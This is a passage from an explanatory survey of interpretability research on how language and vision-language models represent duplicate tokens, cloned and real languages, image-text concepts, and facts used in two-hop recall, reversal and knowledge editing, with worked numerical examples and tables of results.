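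Later layers seem to treat the twins alike even though their embeddings are not identical. Schäfer and colleagues trained the model further on a set of language-understanding tasks, using only one twin from each pair and keeping the embeddings fixed. The model then scored 71% whether it was tested on the twins used in this training or on the other ones. Each token still has two representations, but they play the same role in these tasks.

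### "now" and "Now"

Schäfer and colleagues trained models in which "now" and "Now" shared an index, and did the same for tokens that differed in a space or a plural "s". Merging all three kinds of near-duplicate removed 29% of the vocabulary and raised perplexity from 20.99 to 22.08. The results with exact twins suggested that perplexity would fall by about 0.2 if near-duplicates behaved the same way.

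The model had been using the differences between near-duplicates. "Now" often starts a sentence, and "he" without a space in front may be part of "breathe" rather than a pronoun. The embeddings of near-duplicates reflect these differences, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.4, half that of exact duplicates.

To keep the shared embedding without losing the differences between merged tokens, the researchers then added one learned vector to every token that had lost its capital letter, another to every token that had lost its space, and a third for plurals. This lowered perplexity to 21.15, recovering most of the loss but still slightly worse than leaving the vocabulary unchanged. A single vector for capitalisation probably can't capture everything a capital letter changes, since capitalising "apple" can change its meaning, while capitalising "now" usually doesn't.

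*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) proposes linking variants of a word instead of merging them. Each token keeps its own embedding, and the model adds vectors for the token's first 16 bytes, which roughly correspond to its letters. "Now" and "now" therefore both receive the vectors for "o" and "w".

Merging can still be right for another purpose, as with SAE latents. *SPARSEUP* studies search models that represent a document as a weight for each token in the vocabulary. A query containing "paris" should find a document containing "Paris", so the method merges such variants in the model's output and keeps the highest of their weights. For ModernBERT, this shrank the output vocabulary from about 50,000 entries to 34,000 and raised the average retrieval score by about 1.5 points. The input vocabulary did not change, so the model could still use the differences between variants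 in the text it read.

### Cloned languages

The twins appeared side by side in the same sentences, a great advantage that translations of a word rarely have. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) again duplicated every token, but used only one of the two vocabularies in each passage. This created two cloned languages, EN₁ and EN₂, with the same grammar, meanings and word frequencies but no tokens in common.

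| Training data (total 1.2 billion tokens unless stated) | Perplexity on EN₁ | Perplexity on EN₂ |
|---|---|---|
| EN₁ only | 21.9 | |
| EN₁ only, half the total | 25.3 | |
| EN₁ only, a tenth of the total | 48.4 | |
| 50% EN₁, 50% EN₂ | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| 90% EN₁, 10% EN₂ | 22.5 | 32.8 |

When the training text was split evenly between the two languages, the bilingual model did worse than a model trained on half as much text in a single language, so two separate models would have been better. The network had in effect learned English twice, since the embeddings of equivalent tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.02.

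With a 90/10 split, perplexity on the rarer language fell to 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on the same amount of EN₂ text alone. Schäfer and colleagues estimate that a single-language model would need about twice as much text to match this. The cosine similarity of equivalent embeddings rose to 0.28, still far below the 0.8 of the exact twins, so the two languages' representations had only partly merged.

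Two identical languages, EN₁ and EN₂, can end up with unrelated vectors. Suppose the vectors for "dog" and "puppy" are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) in EN₁, and EN₂ rotates both by 90 degrees to (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The two vectors for "dog" are then at right angles, but the dot product of "dog" and "puppy" is 0.8 in both languages, so each language has the same internal structure. If a model compares EN₂ vectors only with other EN₂ vectors, the rotation doesn't change its loss, so nothing favours one arrangement over the other.

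Word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from neighbouring words, has no weights that both cloned languages use, and making one language more common did not bring their vectors closer together. But when exact twins were mixed into the same sentences, word2vec aligned their vectors even more strongly than the transformer did. In a transformer, both cloned languages pass through the same attention heads and neurons. If one language's vectors were rotated relative to the other's, the model would need separate weights to process them, so training favours aligning the two.

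### Why shared gradients favour union

The gradient of the loss on a sentence is the list of slopes that tells training how to change each weight. Let g₁ be the gradient for a sentence in EN₁ and g₂ the gradient for the same sentence in EN₂. If training takes a small step of size η to lower the loss on the first sentence, the loss on the second changes by approximately

−η(g₁ · g₂) = −η‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ cos(g₁, g₂)

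A positive cosine between the gradients means that learning from one language also helps with the other. In the 50/50 model, the average cosine was 0.07. If the gradients have equal length, a step on the EN₁ sentence helps the EN₂ sentence only 7% as much as a step on the EN₂ sentence itself would. In the 90/10 model, the cosine was 0.53, so the figure is 53%. Real gradients differ in length and the training method rescales them, so these percentages are rough.

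The process can reinforce itself. When an EN₂ embedding moves closer to its EN₁ equivalent, sentences in the two languages activate more of the same neurons. Their gradients then become more similar, and later updates to the same weights improve the model's performance in both languages.

An imbalance between two languages in the training data plausibly leads a model to start sharing circuits between them, because it develops useful circuits for the common language first. The model has little text from which to build separate circuits for the rare language, and mapping that language's tokens onto the existing circuits lowers the loss faster. With an even split, the model develops circuits for both languages at the same pace and gains little by switching either language to the other's circuits.

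An experiment on the order of training supports this explanation. Schäfer and colleagues trained a model on a 90/10 split of the two languages for the first half of training and a 10/90 split for the second, so the totals were still equal. With three times the usual amount of data, the model reached perplexities of 21.5 and 19.3 on the two languages, compared with 22.2 on both for a constant 50/50 split. Giving one language a head start therefore improved results on both. A complete switch, from only EN₁ to only EN₂, failed because the model forgot EN₁.

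Limited capacity also seems to encourage sharing. A model trained on data divided evenly among ten cloned languages reached a perplexity of about 35.5 on each, far better than the 48.4 of a model trained on only a tenth of the data. A small network may have enough capacity to learn two separate copies of English but not ten.

### Evidence from real languages

The effect of imbalance is much less clear for English and French. In a 90/10 mixture with separate vocabularies, the model's perplexity on French was 31.9, only slightly better than the 34.1 of a model trained on the same French text alone. Sharing the tokens that occur in both languages lowered it to 29.0. The benefit tended to disappear with longer training but grew in a larger model.

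Schäfer and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations on translated sentences and found no greater similarity in the imbalanced models than in the balanced ones. Gradients were about equally similar in both. These results therefore don't support closer alignment as the explanation for the benefit to French. They suggest that models as small as theirs may rely on surface patterns, which cloned languages share but English and French do not.

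Later work has not settled the question. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) notes that models trained mostly on one language often match or beat models trained on more balanced text, but these models also differ in many other ways. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) finds that grammatical concepts generalise across languages equally well after balanced and imbalanced training. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) suggests why imbalance might even hinder union. In its experiments, knowing the language of a text was highly informative for a model trained on imbalanced data but uninformative for one trained on balanced data. The benefit of tracking the language could lead a model to process languages separately.

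### Shared latents in large models

Large models share much of their processing between languages. Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of the network's multilayer perceptrons. Its latents can write to several later layers.

The three prompts activated many of the same latents for smallness and oppositeness, which in turn activated latents for largeness. Other latents tracked the prompt's language and determined whether the answer was "large" or its French or Chinese equivalent. Of the 27 latents in the language-independent groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three diagrams.

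The researchers then changed one part of the process at a time. They suppressed the latents for "opposite" and activated latents for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model answered with a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the latents for "small" with latents for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language, and replacing the language latents changed the language of the answer. This is stronger evidence of union than shared activation alone, because later layers used the substituted latents in the same way in all three languages. However, the synonym experiment needed activations about six times their normal strength, so the latents probably capture only part of the mechanism.

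To test more than one example, the researchers translated paragraphs on many topics and counted the latents active on each version. Their overlap score is the number active on both versions divided by the number active on at least one. If 60 latents are active in English, 50 in French and 30 in both, the score is 30/80, or about 0.38. The overlap was highest in the middle layers and low at both ends of the network. According to Anthropic, the proportion of latents shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

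Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether this pattern depends on a dominant language. They trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with between 20% and 90% of the text in English. For each latent, they calculated the share p of its active passages that came from each language, and combined the shares into a score:

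score = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

A latent that is active only in French scores 0, one that is equally active in two languages scores 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the average score rose towards the middle layers and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English. The same pattern appeared in a model trained on equal amounts of the four other languages and no English. A dominant language is therefore not necessary for union, even if it helps in the cloned-language experiments. The pattern was absent in models with only four layers.

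These scores measure when a latent is active, not what it represents. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that the first latents to work across languages in the model BLOOM responded to punctuation, which many languages share.

Models tend to share more features across languages as training proceeds. Early in training, BLOOM often had separate latents for the same grammatical role in different languages, and these later merged. More abstract shared latents also appeared, such as one for the concept of a boss. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reports a similar shift in individual neurons, from responding to a concept in one language to responding to it in several. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) finds that a shared concept space appears early and stays fairly stable, but how well each language aligns with it depends on the training data and on how similar the language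 is to others.

Many representations remain specific to one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) finds language-specific latents mainly in the middle and late layers, and reports that they influence the language of the output. Harrasse and colleagues suppressed one language and substituted another by changing a small set of latents in the final layers. A network whose middle layers are shared across languages can therefore still have separate representations of the words for "large", as well as a shared representation of their meaning.

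A representation shared by two languages can also differ from the one either language would have had alone. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models that had learned different second languages or none. The second language shifted how the models represented English concepts such as "wedding dress" relative to other concepts, even after the researchers aligned the models' representations.

### English first, then the content

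A shared representation could still favour one language. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared latents for largeness had stronger direct effects on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages, which makes English something like the default output.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used activation patching to find out when the content and language of a model's output are determined. They looked for passages that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, such as from Hindi into English and from Kashmiri into English. They then copied the activation at the last token of the prompt from the successful run into the unsuccessful one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied an activation from a successful run on a different passage, which could also carry the instruction to write English but not the right content.

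In the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4b, there were three stages:

1. At layers 15 and 16, an activation from any run with English as its target could switch the output to English. The passage it came from made no measurable difference.
2. At layer 17, the right passage began to matter. When both runs had the same target language, the matching activation improved the translation score by 1.8 points, while the activation from another passage lowered it by 2.4.
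3. Around layer 24, the model settled on a particular target language other than English.

The order was the same in two other models. The second stage is good evidence of shared content, because later layers processing a Kashmiri prompt could use what the model had extracted from a Hindi sentence. The gain was small, but the experiment changed only one vector in the run.

Patching the same layer had a much larger effect on a multiple-choice reading test. Accuracy rose from 22% to 71% when the activation came from the same question in another language, and stayed near the 25% expected from guessing when it came from a different question. This result is weaker evidence for shared concepts, though, because the answer was a letter from A to D in every language, so the patch might have carried only the letter.

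The study also shows that failing to find an SAE latent does not prove that the network lacks a representation. The switch to English behaved like a single direction in the network, but no set of latents that Qian and Scherrer tried could reproduce it. A clear latent may also have little effect at the position where researchers find it. The later distinction between related target languages had clear latents, but changing them at the last token of the prompt did not change the output language.

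### Images and text

Photographs and captions have even less in common than two languages. Vision-language models such as CLIP use one network to turn an image into a vector and another to turn a text into a vector of the same length. Training moves the vectors of an image and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart, so one might expect "dog" to have the same direction in both kinds of vector.

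In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this in four such models: CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. They trained one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors, then looked for pairs of latents, one from each SAE, that tended to be active on an image and its caption. They measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the decoder directions in each pair. Pairs with more strongly correlated activations were closer together, but even among pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8, the distances did not cluster around zero. They call this difference in direction between image and text latents cross-modal feature heterogeneity.

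A second test, which did not rely on correlated activations, used 65 object categories that people had labelled in photographs. For each category, the researchers independently found the image latent and the text latent that best detected it. The mean cosine distance between the two directions was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees.

Some of this distance could come from the SAEs, since two SAEs trained on the same data also learn somewhat different directions. When matched latents from SAEs with different random seeds were compared, the mean distance was 0.168 between two image SAEs, 0.170 between two text SAEs, and 0.560 between an image SAE and a text SAE. Random variation therefore accounts for only part of the gap. When the researchers kept only the latents that were most stable between seeds, the distance between images and text fell to about 0.27. This suggests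 that the most stable features differ less between images and text than the average implies, but they still differ.

One explanation is that contrastive training, which pulls matching pairs together, gives more weight to features that are often active. It may therefore align "dog" well and a rare breed less well. Similarly, the twin tokens' embeddings were closest when the tokens were frequent.

### Two latents in a wide dictionary, too few in a narrow one

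Suppose an SAE is trained on image and text vectors together, and "dog" has an image direction and a text direction with a cosine similarity of 0.489. If the SAE has enough latents, it can give each direction its own latent and reconstruct both exactly. A single latent halfway between them would miss (1 − 0.489)/2, or about 26%, of the squared length of each. Reconstruction error is therefore lower with two latents, one for dogs in images and one for dogs in text. Earlier researchers had observed this outcome and called it modality split.

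Lee and colleagues prove a general version. If very few features are active at once and the SAE has at least twice as many latents as there are concepts, a dictionary with a separate latent for every image direction and every text direction minimises the main part of the reconstruction error. This split follows a difference in the network's own vectors, unlike the splits of a binary attribute described earlier.

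An SAE with too few latents has to put some directions together, but it groups them by angle and strength, not by meaning. Suppose pictured dogs lie at 0 degrees, pictured wolves at 20 degrees and written dogs at 60 degrees, all equally common and strong, and the SAE has only two latents. It must choose which pair will share one:

| Directions that share a latent | Angle between them | Total squared error |
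|---|---|---|
| Pictured dogs and pictured wolves | 20° | 0.06 |
| Pictured wolves and written dogs | 40° | 0.23 |
| Pictured dogs and written dogs | 60° | 0.50 |

The best choice merges dogs with wolves but still represents "dog" with two latents. So a narrower dictionary can lose the distinction between two concepts without combining the two forms of either concept.

### Forced alignment and matching afterwards

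Other researchers had tried to fix modality split by adding a term to the training loss that rewards an SAE for using the same latents on an image and its caption. One such term, the group-sparse loss, squares each latent's activations on the image and the caption, adds the two squares and takes the square root. It then sums the results over all latents and multiplies the total by a constant λ.

Take one concept of strength 1 whose two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. With separate latents, the penalty is 2λ and the reconstruction error is 0. With one shared latent halfway between the directions, both activations are about 0.87, so the penalty is only 1.22λ, but the errors on the image and the caption add up to 0.5. There are three possible outcomes:

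- If λ is below about 0.64, separate latents have the lower loss, and the split remains.
- If λ is between about 0.64 and 1.22, the shared latent wins, at the cost of a quarter of each vector's squared length.
- If λ is above about 1.22, the loss is lowest when no latent is active at all.

No value of λ gives both a shared latent and an exact reconstruction, because one latent has only one direction. Lee and colleagues prove a similar trade-off for a second method, the Iso-Energy loss.

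Their own method keeps the directions separate, so in the terms used here it links the image and text representations instead of merging them. They train one SAE on images and one on text, then calculate how strongly each image latent's activations correlate with each text latent's on matching image-text pairs. They find the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest total correlation and renumber the text latents so that paired latents have the same number. Renumbering doesn't change the directions, so the reconstruction stays the same.

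They compared the methods on CLIP, using the same total number of SAE parameters for each. One test used the latents' activations to pick out the caption of a photograph. Another checked how often the best image latent and the best text latent for one of the 65 categories had the same number:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Correct caption ranked first | Categories matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 16 |
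| Shared SAE with Iso-Energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7% | 18 |
| Shared SAE with group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1% | 5 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 29 |

Matching the separate SAEs afterwards did best on all three measures here. Without that step, they almost never found the right caption, because their features were numbered in unrelated orders. But the group-sparse loss did slightly better at classifying images (26.6% against 25.1%). A single shared SAE also reconstructed the vectors better in simulations where the image and text directions were identical, because separate SAEs waste capacity when there is no difference to preserve.

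Pairing latents one-to-one is also too simple here, as it is between SAEs of different widths. It matched fewer than half of the 65 categories. In a single run, a method that let latents mix found the right caption 25.5% of the time, compared with 18.7% for one-to-one pairing. But mixing makes individual latents harder to interpret, so the better method depends on whether the user wants to search for images or explain the model.

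Whether CLIP has one concept of a dog or two depends partly on how we count. CLIP normally compares an image vector with a text vector by their cosine similarity, and two "dog" directions with a similarity of 0.489 still raise that score. Their functions partly overlap, but replacing either direction with the other would change the result. Lee and colleagues studied only models that encode images and text with separate networks. In a model that passes both through the same later layers, the shared weights would make the directions more likely to align during training, as they did for cloned languages.

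## Facts and entities stored in more than one place

The cloned languages came to share representations partly because both passed through the same weights. But the layers of a transformer normally have separate weights. A later layer can't automatically use a fact that training stored in an earlier one, so the network may need to store some facts twice.

### Two lookups in a fixed order

To work out when Barack's wife was born, a model needs two facts: Barack's wife is Michelle, and Michelle was born in 1964. Researchers call Michelle the bridge entity because she links the two. A model that writes out its reasoning can produce the word "Michelle", which then enters the network again at the first layer. A model that has to answer immediately has only one pass through the layers. If it identifies Michelle at layer 5, only later layers can look up her birth year, so it can't use a copy of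 that fact stored in layers 1 to 5.

One copy of each fact at the right depth would be enough for this question. But the model has to recall "Barack's wife is Michelle" first here and second when answering "Who is the wife of the 44th president?" To recall the fact at either step, it needs two copies or a store that both early and late layers can use.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied this in an artificial world with 2,000 entities and 20 random facts about each. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts, one at a time, and on many two-step questions. They kept 5% of the facts out of the questions.

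After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered over 99% of its training questions correctly, but at most 9.2% of new two-step questions about the other facts. With roughly 50 times as much training, its accuracy on the new questions rose to almost 100%. This is an example of grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Accuracy on questions that combined two isolated facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

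### The second copy

To see what had changed, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer to show which token it favours. For the question about Barack's wife, the activation at "wife" would already favour "Michelle" by layer 5, even before grokking. But replacing that activation with one from a different question rarely changed the answer before grokking and often changed it afterwards. During grokking, the upper layers learned to look up the second fact from the bridge entity.

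The researchers explain the delay by how much each solution has to store. Suppose there are nine two-step training questions for every fact that can appear in one:

- Memorising every answer takes 40,000 entries for the single facts and 9 × 38,000 = 342,000 for the two-step questions, or 382,000 in all.
- Looking up the facts in sequence takes 40,000 entries in the lower layers and at most 38,000 copies in the upper layers, or 78,000 in all.

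The network learns the memorising solution first, but weight decay favours the smaller one. As expected from this explanation, stronger weight decay made grokking faster. A higher ratio of two-step questions to facts also made it faster, but adding more data at the same ratio made no difference.

The explanation also accounts for the isolated facts, which never came second in a training question, so nothing in training rewarded a copy of them in the upper layers. On the questions the model failed, the layer-5 activations still contained the correct bridge entity and the second relation, but the second lookup was missing.

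A comparison task supports this account. When the model had to say which of two people was older, it could look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, so it needed no second copy. It succeeded on isolated facts in this task.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the two positions separately. Their model eventually improved on questions where an isolated fact came first, but never on questions where one came second. They then continued training only the upper layers on isolated facts, feeding in internal activations instead of tokens. This greatly improved accuracy on the failing questions, although the extra training included no two-step examples. The improvement is good evidence that the upper layers had lacked the facts rather than the ability to combine them.

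### Sharing weights across layers

If the upper layers reused the lower layers' weights, a single copy could serve both lookups. Wang and colleagues tested this by making layers 5 to 8 use the same weights as layers 1 to 4. The model did learn to combine isolated facts, though much more slowly than the others. Transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly are called looped transformers.

Looping doesn't make every new fact usable. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, trained a looped model until it had grokked, then taught it 2,000 new facts. The model could often use a new fact in the first step. When the new fact was needed in the second step, the model found the right bridge entity but failed to complete the answer. Sharing weights gives both lookups access to the same stored facts, but the bridge entity still has to be represented in a form that can retrieve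 them.

The training method matters too. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that controlled studies usually train a model to predict only the answer, while language models learn to predict every token. They designed looped models that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as a token embedding. Two of the three versions were almost perfect when trained only on answers, but with training on every token, accuracy rose and then declined. The models could still recall both facts, and the problem arose in the second step.

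Longer chains are even harder. In experiments with small models, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found that the number of layers required grows linearly with the number of steps, and the amount of training data required grows exponentially (*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*).

### The reversal curse

An entity can also have separate representations in different parts of a network. This is one proposed explanation of the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction fails to recall it in the other. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him when asked who her son was.

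A fair test of the reversal curse needs the correct inverse relation, such as "son of" for "mother of" when the child is male. The curse is often summarised as learning "A is B" but not "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that this shorthand can mislead, because swapping the two names doesn't always give a valid statement. For example, "every dog is an animal" does not imply that every animal is a dog.

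Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the reversal curse to a failure of conceptual binding, which means joining pieces of information about one thing into unified knowledge. When a model processes "Tom Smith's wife is", its lower layers turn the name "Tom Smith" into a representation of the person. Its upper layers then form a representation of Mary Stone to output her name. If a later question begins with "Mary Stone", the lower layers have to represent her as a subject. According to Wang and Sun, nothing ensures that this representation connects to the one the upper layers formed when she was the answer.

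To test the idea, they first replaced each entity's name with a single learned vector. The model picked an answer by comparing its prediction with every entity's vector. For one group of entities, the training data included every fact in both directions, so the model could learn how six pairs of inverse relations worked. For a second group, the data included each fact in only one direction, and they tested the model on the other.

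The researchers scored the models by mean reciprocal rank. A correct answer in first place scores 1, in second place 1/2, in third place 1/3, and so on, and the final score is the average. Ordinary transformers with between 1 and 18 layers reached best scores of 0.81 to 0.98 during training, which means the correct entity was usually at or near the top of the list.

Wang and Sun then gave every entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and trained the models to predict tokens as usual. Accuracy on reversed facts was 0.0%, regardless of the number of layers. It made no difference whether the models used the same vectors for input and output tokens, so sharing representations of individual tokens was not enough for the models to reverse facts.

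Their remedy was a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design that predicts an internal representation instead of the next token. A recognition module turns a name into a vector for the entity, and a semantic module on top predicts the vector of the entity that answers the question. Training moves this prediction towards the recognition module's vector for the correct entity and away from its vectors for other entities in the batch. The same module therefore represents Mary Stone whether she is the subject or the answer. With this design, the model could reverse many facts it had seen in only one direction.

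### Entanglement during learning

Deeper versions of these models were worse at reversal, which Wang and Sun attribute to a second problem, entanglement. A transformer's lower layers compute an entity's vector from its name, so training cannot change that vector without changing weights that other names also use.

Suppose two entities have vectors a and b, which the last layer of the recognition module computes from shared weight vectors v₁ to vₙ:

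a = α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ and b = β₁v₁ + … + βₙvₙ

The numbers α and β are the activations of that layer's neurons for each name. Let gₐ and g_b be the directions in which a and b should move to lower the loss fastest. A training step of size η on both entities then gives

change in a = η(‖α‖²gₐ + (α · β)g_b)

The second term moves a in the direction meant for b. If α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), the names share one active neuron, and the change in a is η(2gₐ + g_b). When gₐ = (1, 0) and g_b = (−2, 0), the two terms cancel and a does not move. This kind of overlap helped the cloned languages, whose twin tokens had the same meaning, but here it mixes up two different people because their names are similar.

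Wang and Sun checked this by changing how many entities shared each first name or surname. More sharing made reversal much worse, and the scores of deeper models fell almost to zero when each name belonged to 20 entities. Making the layers wider helped a little. Replacing the last recognition layer with a memory layer, which is very wide but has only a few units active at once, helped a lot because each name then had practically its own vector. Two wide ordinary layers had nearly as many parameters as the memory layer but did much worse, so capacity alone doesn't explain the improvement.

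A memory layer in an ordinary transformer did not produce reversal, so consistent representations were also necessary. These experiments are good evidence that one shared, separable representation of each entity is enough for reversal. They are weaker evidence about why large language models fail, because the researchers had to specify where in the network the entity representations should be. The memory layer also relies on each entity having only one name, and Wang and Sun expect it to hinder learning when an entity has two.

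### Explanations based on the training objective

A simpler explanation is that if a comes before b in every training sentence, next-token training directly raises the probability of b given a, but not the probability of a given b.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GLM, a language model that can be trained in two ways. The researchers taught it invented facts that always put a person's name before a description, then gave it the description and asked for the name. With next-token training, models with 2 billion and 10 billion parameters both scored 0%. With blank infilling, where the model fills in hidden text using the words on both sides, they scored 88% and 74%.

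The objective matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. In Wang and Sun's experiment without names, the models only predicted the second entity from the first, but still learned to reverse facts. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) also reports reversal in next-token models after changing only the training data.

Training in both directions may make the network store the fact twice. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two training objectives of this kind on four sets of reversal questions. The models could answer reversed questions only if training had explicitly required them to predict the first entity. Their internal representations showed little sign of a single entry serving both directions, and were consistent with two separate entries. A model that answers correctly in both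 directions can therefore still have two copies of the fact, which someone would have to correct separately.

### Editing one fact

Suppose a model has learned that Lena works for Acme, that Acme is in Oslo, and that Bolt is in Turin. An engineer adjusts a few weights to change Lena's employer to Bolt, and the model now answers "Bolt" when asked where she works. It should also answer "Turin" when asked which city her employer is in. If it still answers "Oslo", the edit has not propagated.

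Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, measured propagation in four models trained on Wang and colleagues' task: a plain 12-layer transformer, a looped model that applied three layers four times, and a version of each with an added shared memory. The memory consisted of 128 small networks, and the model accessed it three times while computing an answer. Niu trained each model from five random starting points. The measurement included only edits that had changed the direct answer, and only two-step questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

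| Model | Runs that learned to combine isolated facts | Edits that reached the two-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 of 5 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| Looped | 5 of 5 | 0.04 to 0.30 |
| Plain with shared memory | 5 of 5 | 0.71 to 0.96 |
| Looped with shared memory | 5 of 5 | 0.78 to 0.92 |

Either a loop or a memory was enough for learning, because both let the second lookup use the same stored facts as the first. Learning with the memory required consulting it at least twice per answer.

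Training can adjust every weight over many examples, so it doesn't matter how a fact is spread among the shared weights. An edit changes only a few weights, which the engineer chooses by testing the direct question, so it carries over to a two-step question only if that question depends on the same weights. Niu confirmed that it does in the looped model with memory, where the same small network supplied each tested fact both in answer to a direct question and as the second step of a two-step question.

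The plain model had mostly memorised its two-step answers as separate entries, so editing one of the underlying facts did not change them. The looped model's result is harder to explain. Niu's search for editable sites was less thorough in this model than in the memory model, so a better edit might have spread further. The looped model's lead over the plain model also depends largely on one run, which reached 0.30, while the other four stayed between 0.04 and 0.11.

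The edits in the looped model with memory were mostly precise, changing about 0.1% of randomly chosen facts. Facts in the same small network as the edited fact changed more often, up to about half the time when their activations were similar to the edited fact's. With only 13 networks in the memory, edits still carried over to 78% of two-step answers on average.

### Two-step recall in large models

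The experiments on loops and shared memory used small networks and artificial facts, and Niu cautions that they don't show that language models trained on ordinary text behave the same way. Tests of large models give mixed results. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned language models, meaning it trained finished models further, on invented facts. The models recalled every fact but combined them no better than chance unless they wrote out their reasoning.

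Models do better with facts from their original training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models two-step questions, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% right, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% on three-step questions, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. Greenblatt could not fully switch off Gemini's written reasoning and had to discard answers that showed it, so there is a small chance that its scores are too high.

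The models scored 60% and 31% with filler, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question, and 46% and 17% without it. Filler gives a transformer more token positions to compute at, but it adds no layers. If a bridge entity first appears at layer 40, only later layers can use it, whatever the token position. The second lookup must therefore have happened in later layers than the first, but the scores do not show whether the models hold a second copy of each fact or one copy at a depth where the lookup can use it.

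*Physics of Language Models* (2026) suggests that the ability takes a lot of training. In its main comparison, only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% on a very simple two-step question about years of birth. Adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of their advantage over guessing.

### Edits in large models

If a fact needs copies at several depths, an engineer could add them deliberately. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They used ROME, which changes the weights of one multilayer perceptron so that a subject's activation there produces a new object. They applied it to one layer or to several. They then tested two-step questions in which the edited fact came first or second. Specificity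 is the share of similar facts about other subjects for which the model still preferred the original answer.

| Layers edited | Correct, edited fact first | Correct, edited fact second | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

Among single-layer edits, an early edit worked better for the first step and a late edit for the second, which fits the idea of two lookups in sequence. The benefit of six copies is less certain. When the edited fact comes second, its new object is also the correct final answer, so a model that repeats the new object too readily will score well. This seems to have happened, since accuracy on the unedited first step fell from 74.9% to 50.1% and the model's text became repetitive. When the edited fact came first, repeating the new object couldn't help, and six copies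 did slightly worse than one.

Shi (2026) focuses on that harder case in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*. Shi fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on new facts, such as a person's change of citizenship to Japan, then asked two-step questions that relied on those facts. One question, for example, asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models recalled the new facts at least 97% of the time but correctly answered only about 30% of the two-step questions. They had correctly answered 51% to 54% of the same questions with the original facts.

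The cause seems to be a mismatch like the one in Wang and Sun's account. After fine-tuning, the model would output "Japan", but at the end of a phrase like "her country of citizenship", its middle layers still represented the old country about as strongly as before. Shi replaced the activation at that position with the original model's activation for "Japan" in "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to about 54%. Substituting the activation for an unrelated country gave at most 20% accuracy. The later layers could therefore look up the second fact once they received the entity in the right form.

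Shi's own method trains the model to produce that form. It adds a term to the fine-tuning loss:

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the activation at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is the original model's activation for "Japan" in the neutral sentence. Another term keeps the activations for a few other people from changing. With this method, the three models answered 62% to 71% of the two-step questions, more than they had with their original knowledge.

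The choice of target accounted for most of the difference in accuracy. When Shi replaced e with the vector the model uses to output the word "Japan", accuracy was only 22% or 23%. With the input-token vector for "Japan", it was 25% to 27%. So these models have several representations of one country, and only some of them work as the starting point for a second lookup.

The method still had side effects. The models lost 34% to 54% of their previously correct answers about other subjects of the same relation, such as other people's citizenship. With plain fine-tuning, they lost 58% to 74%.

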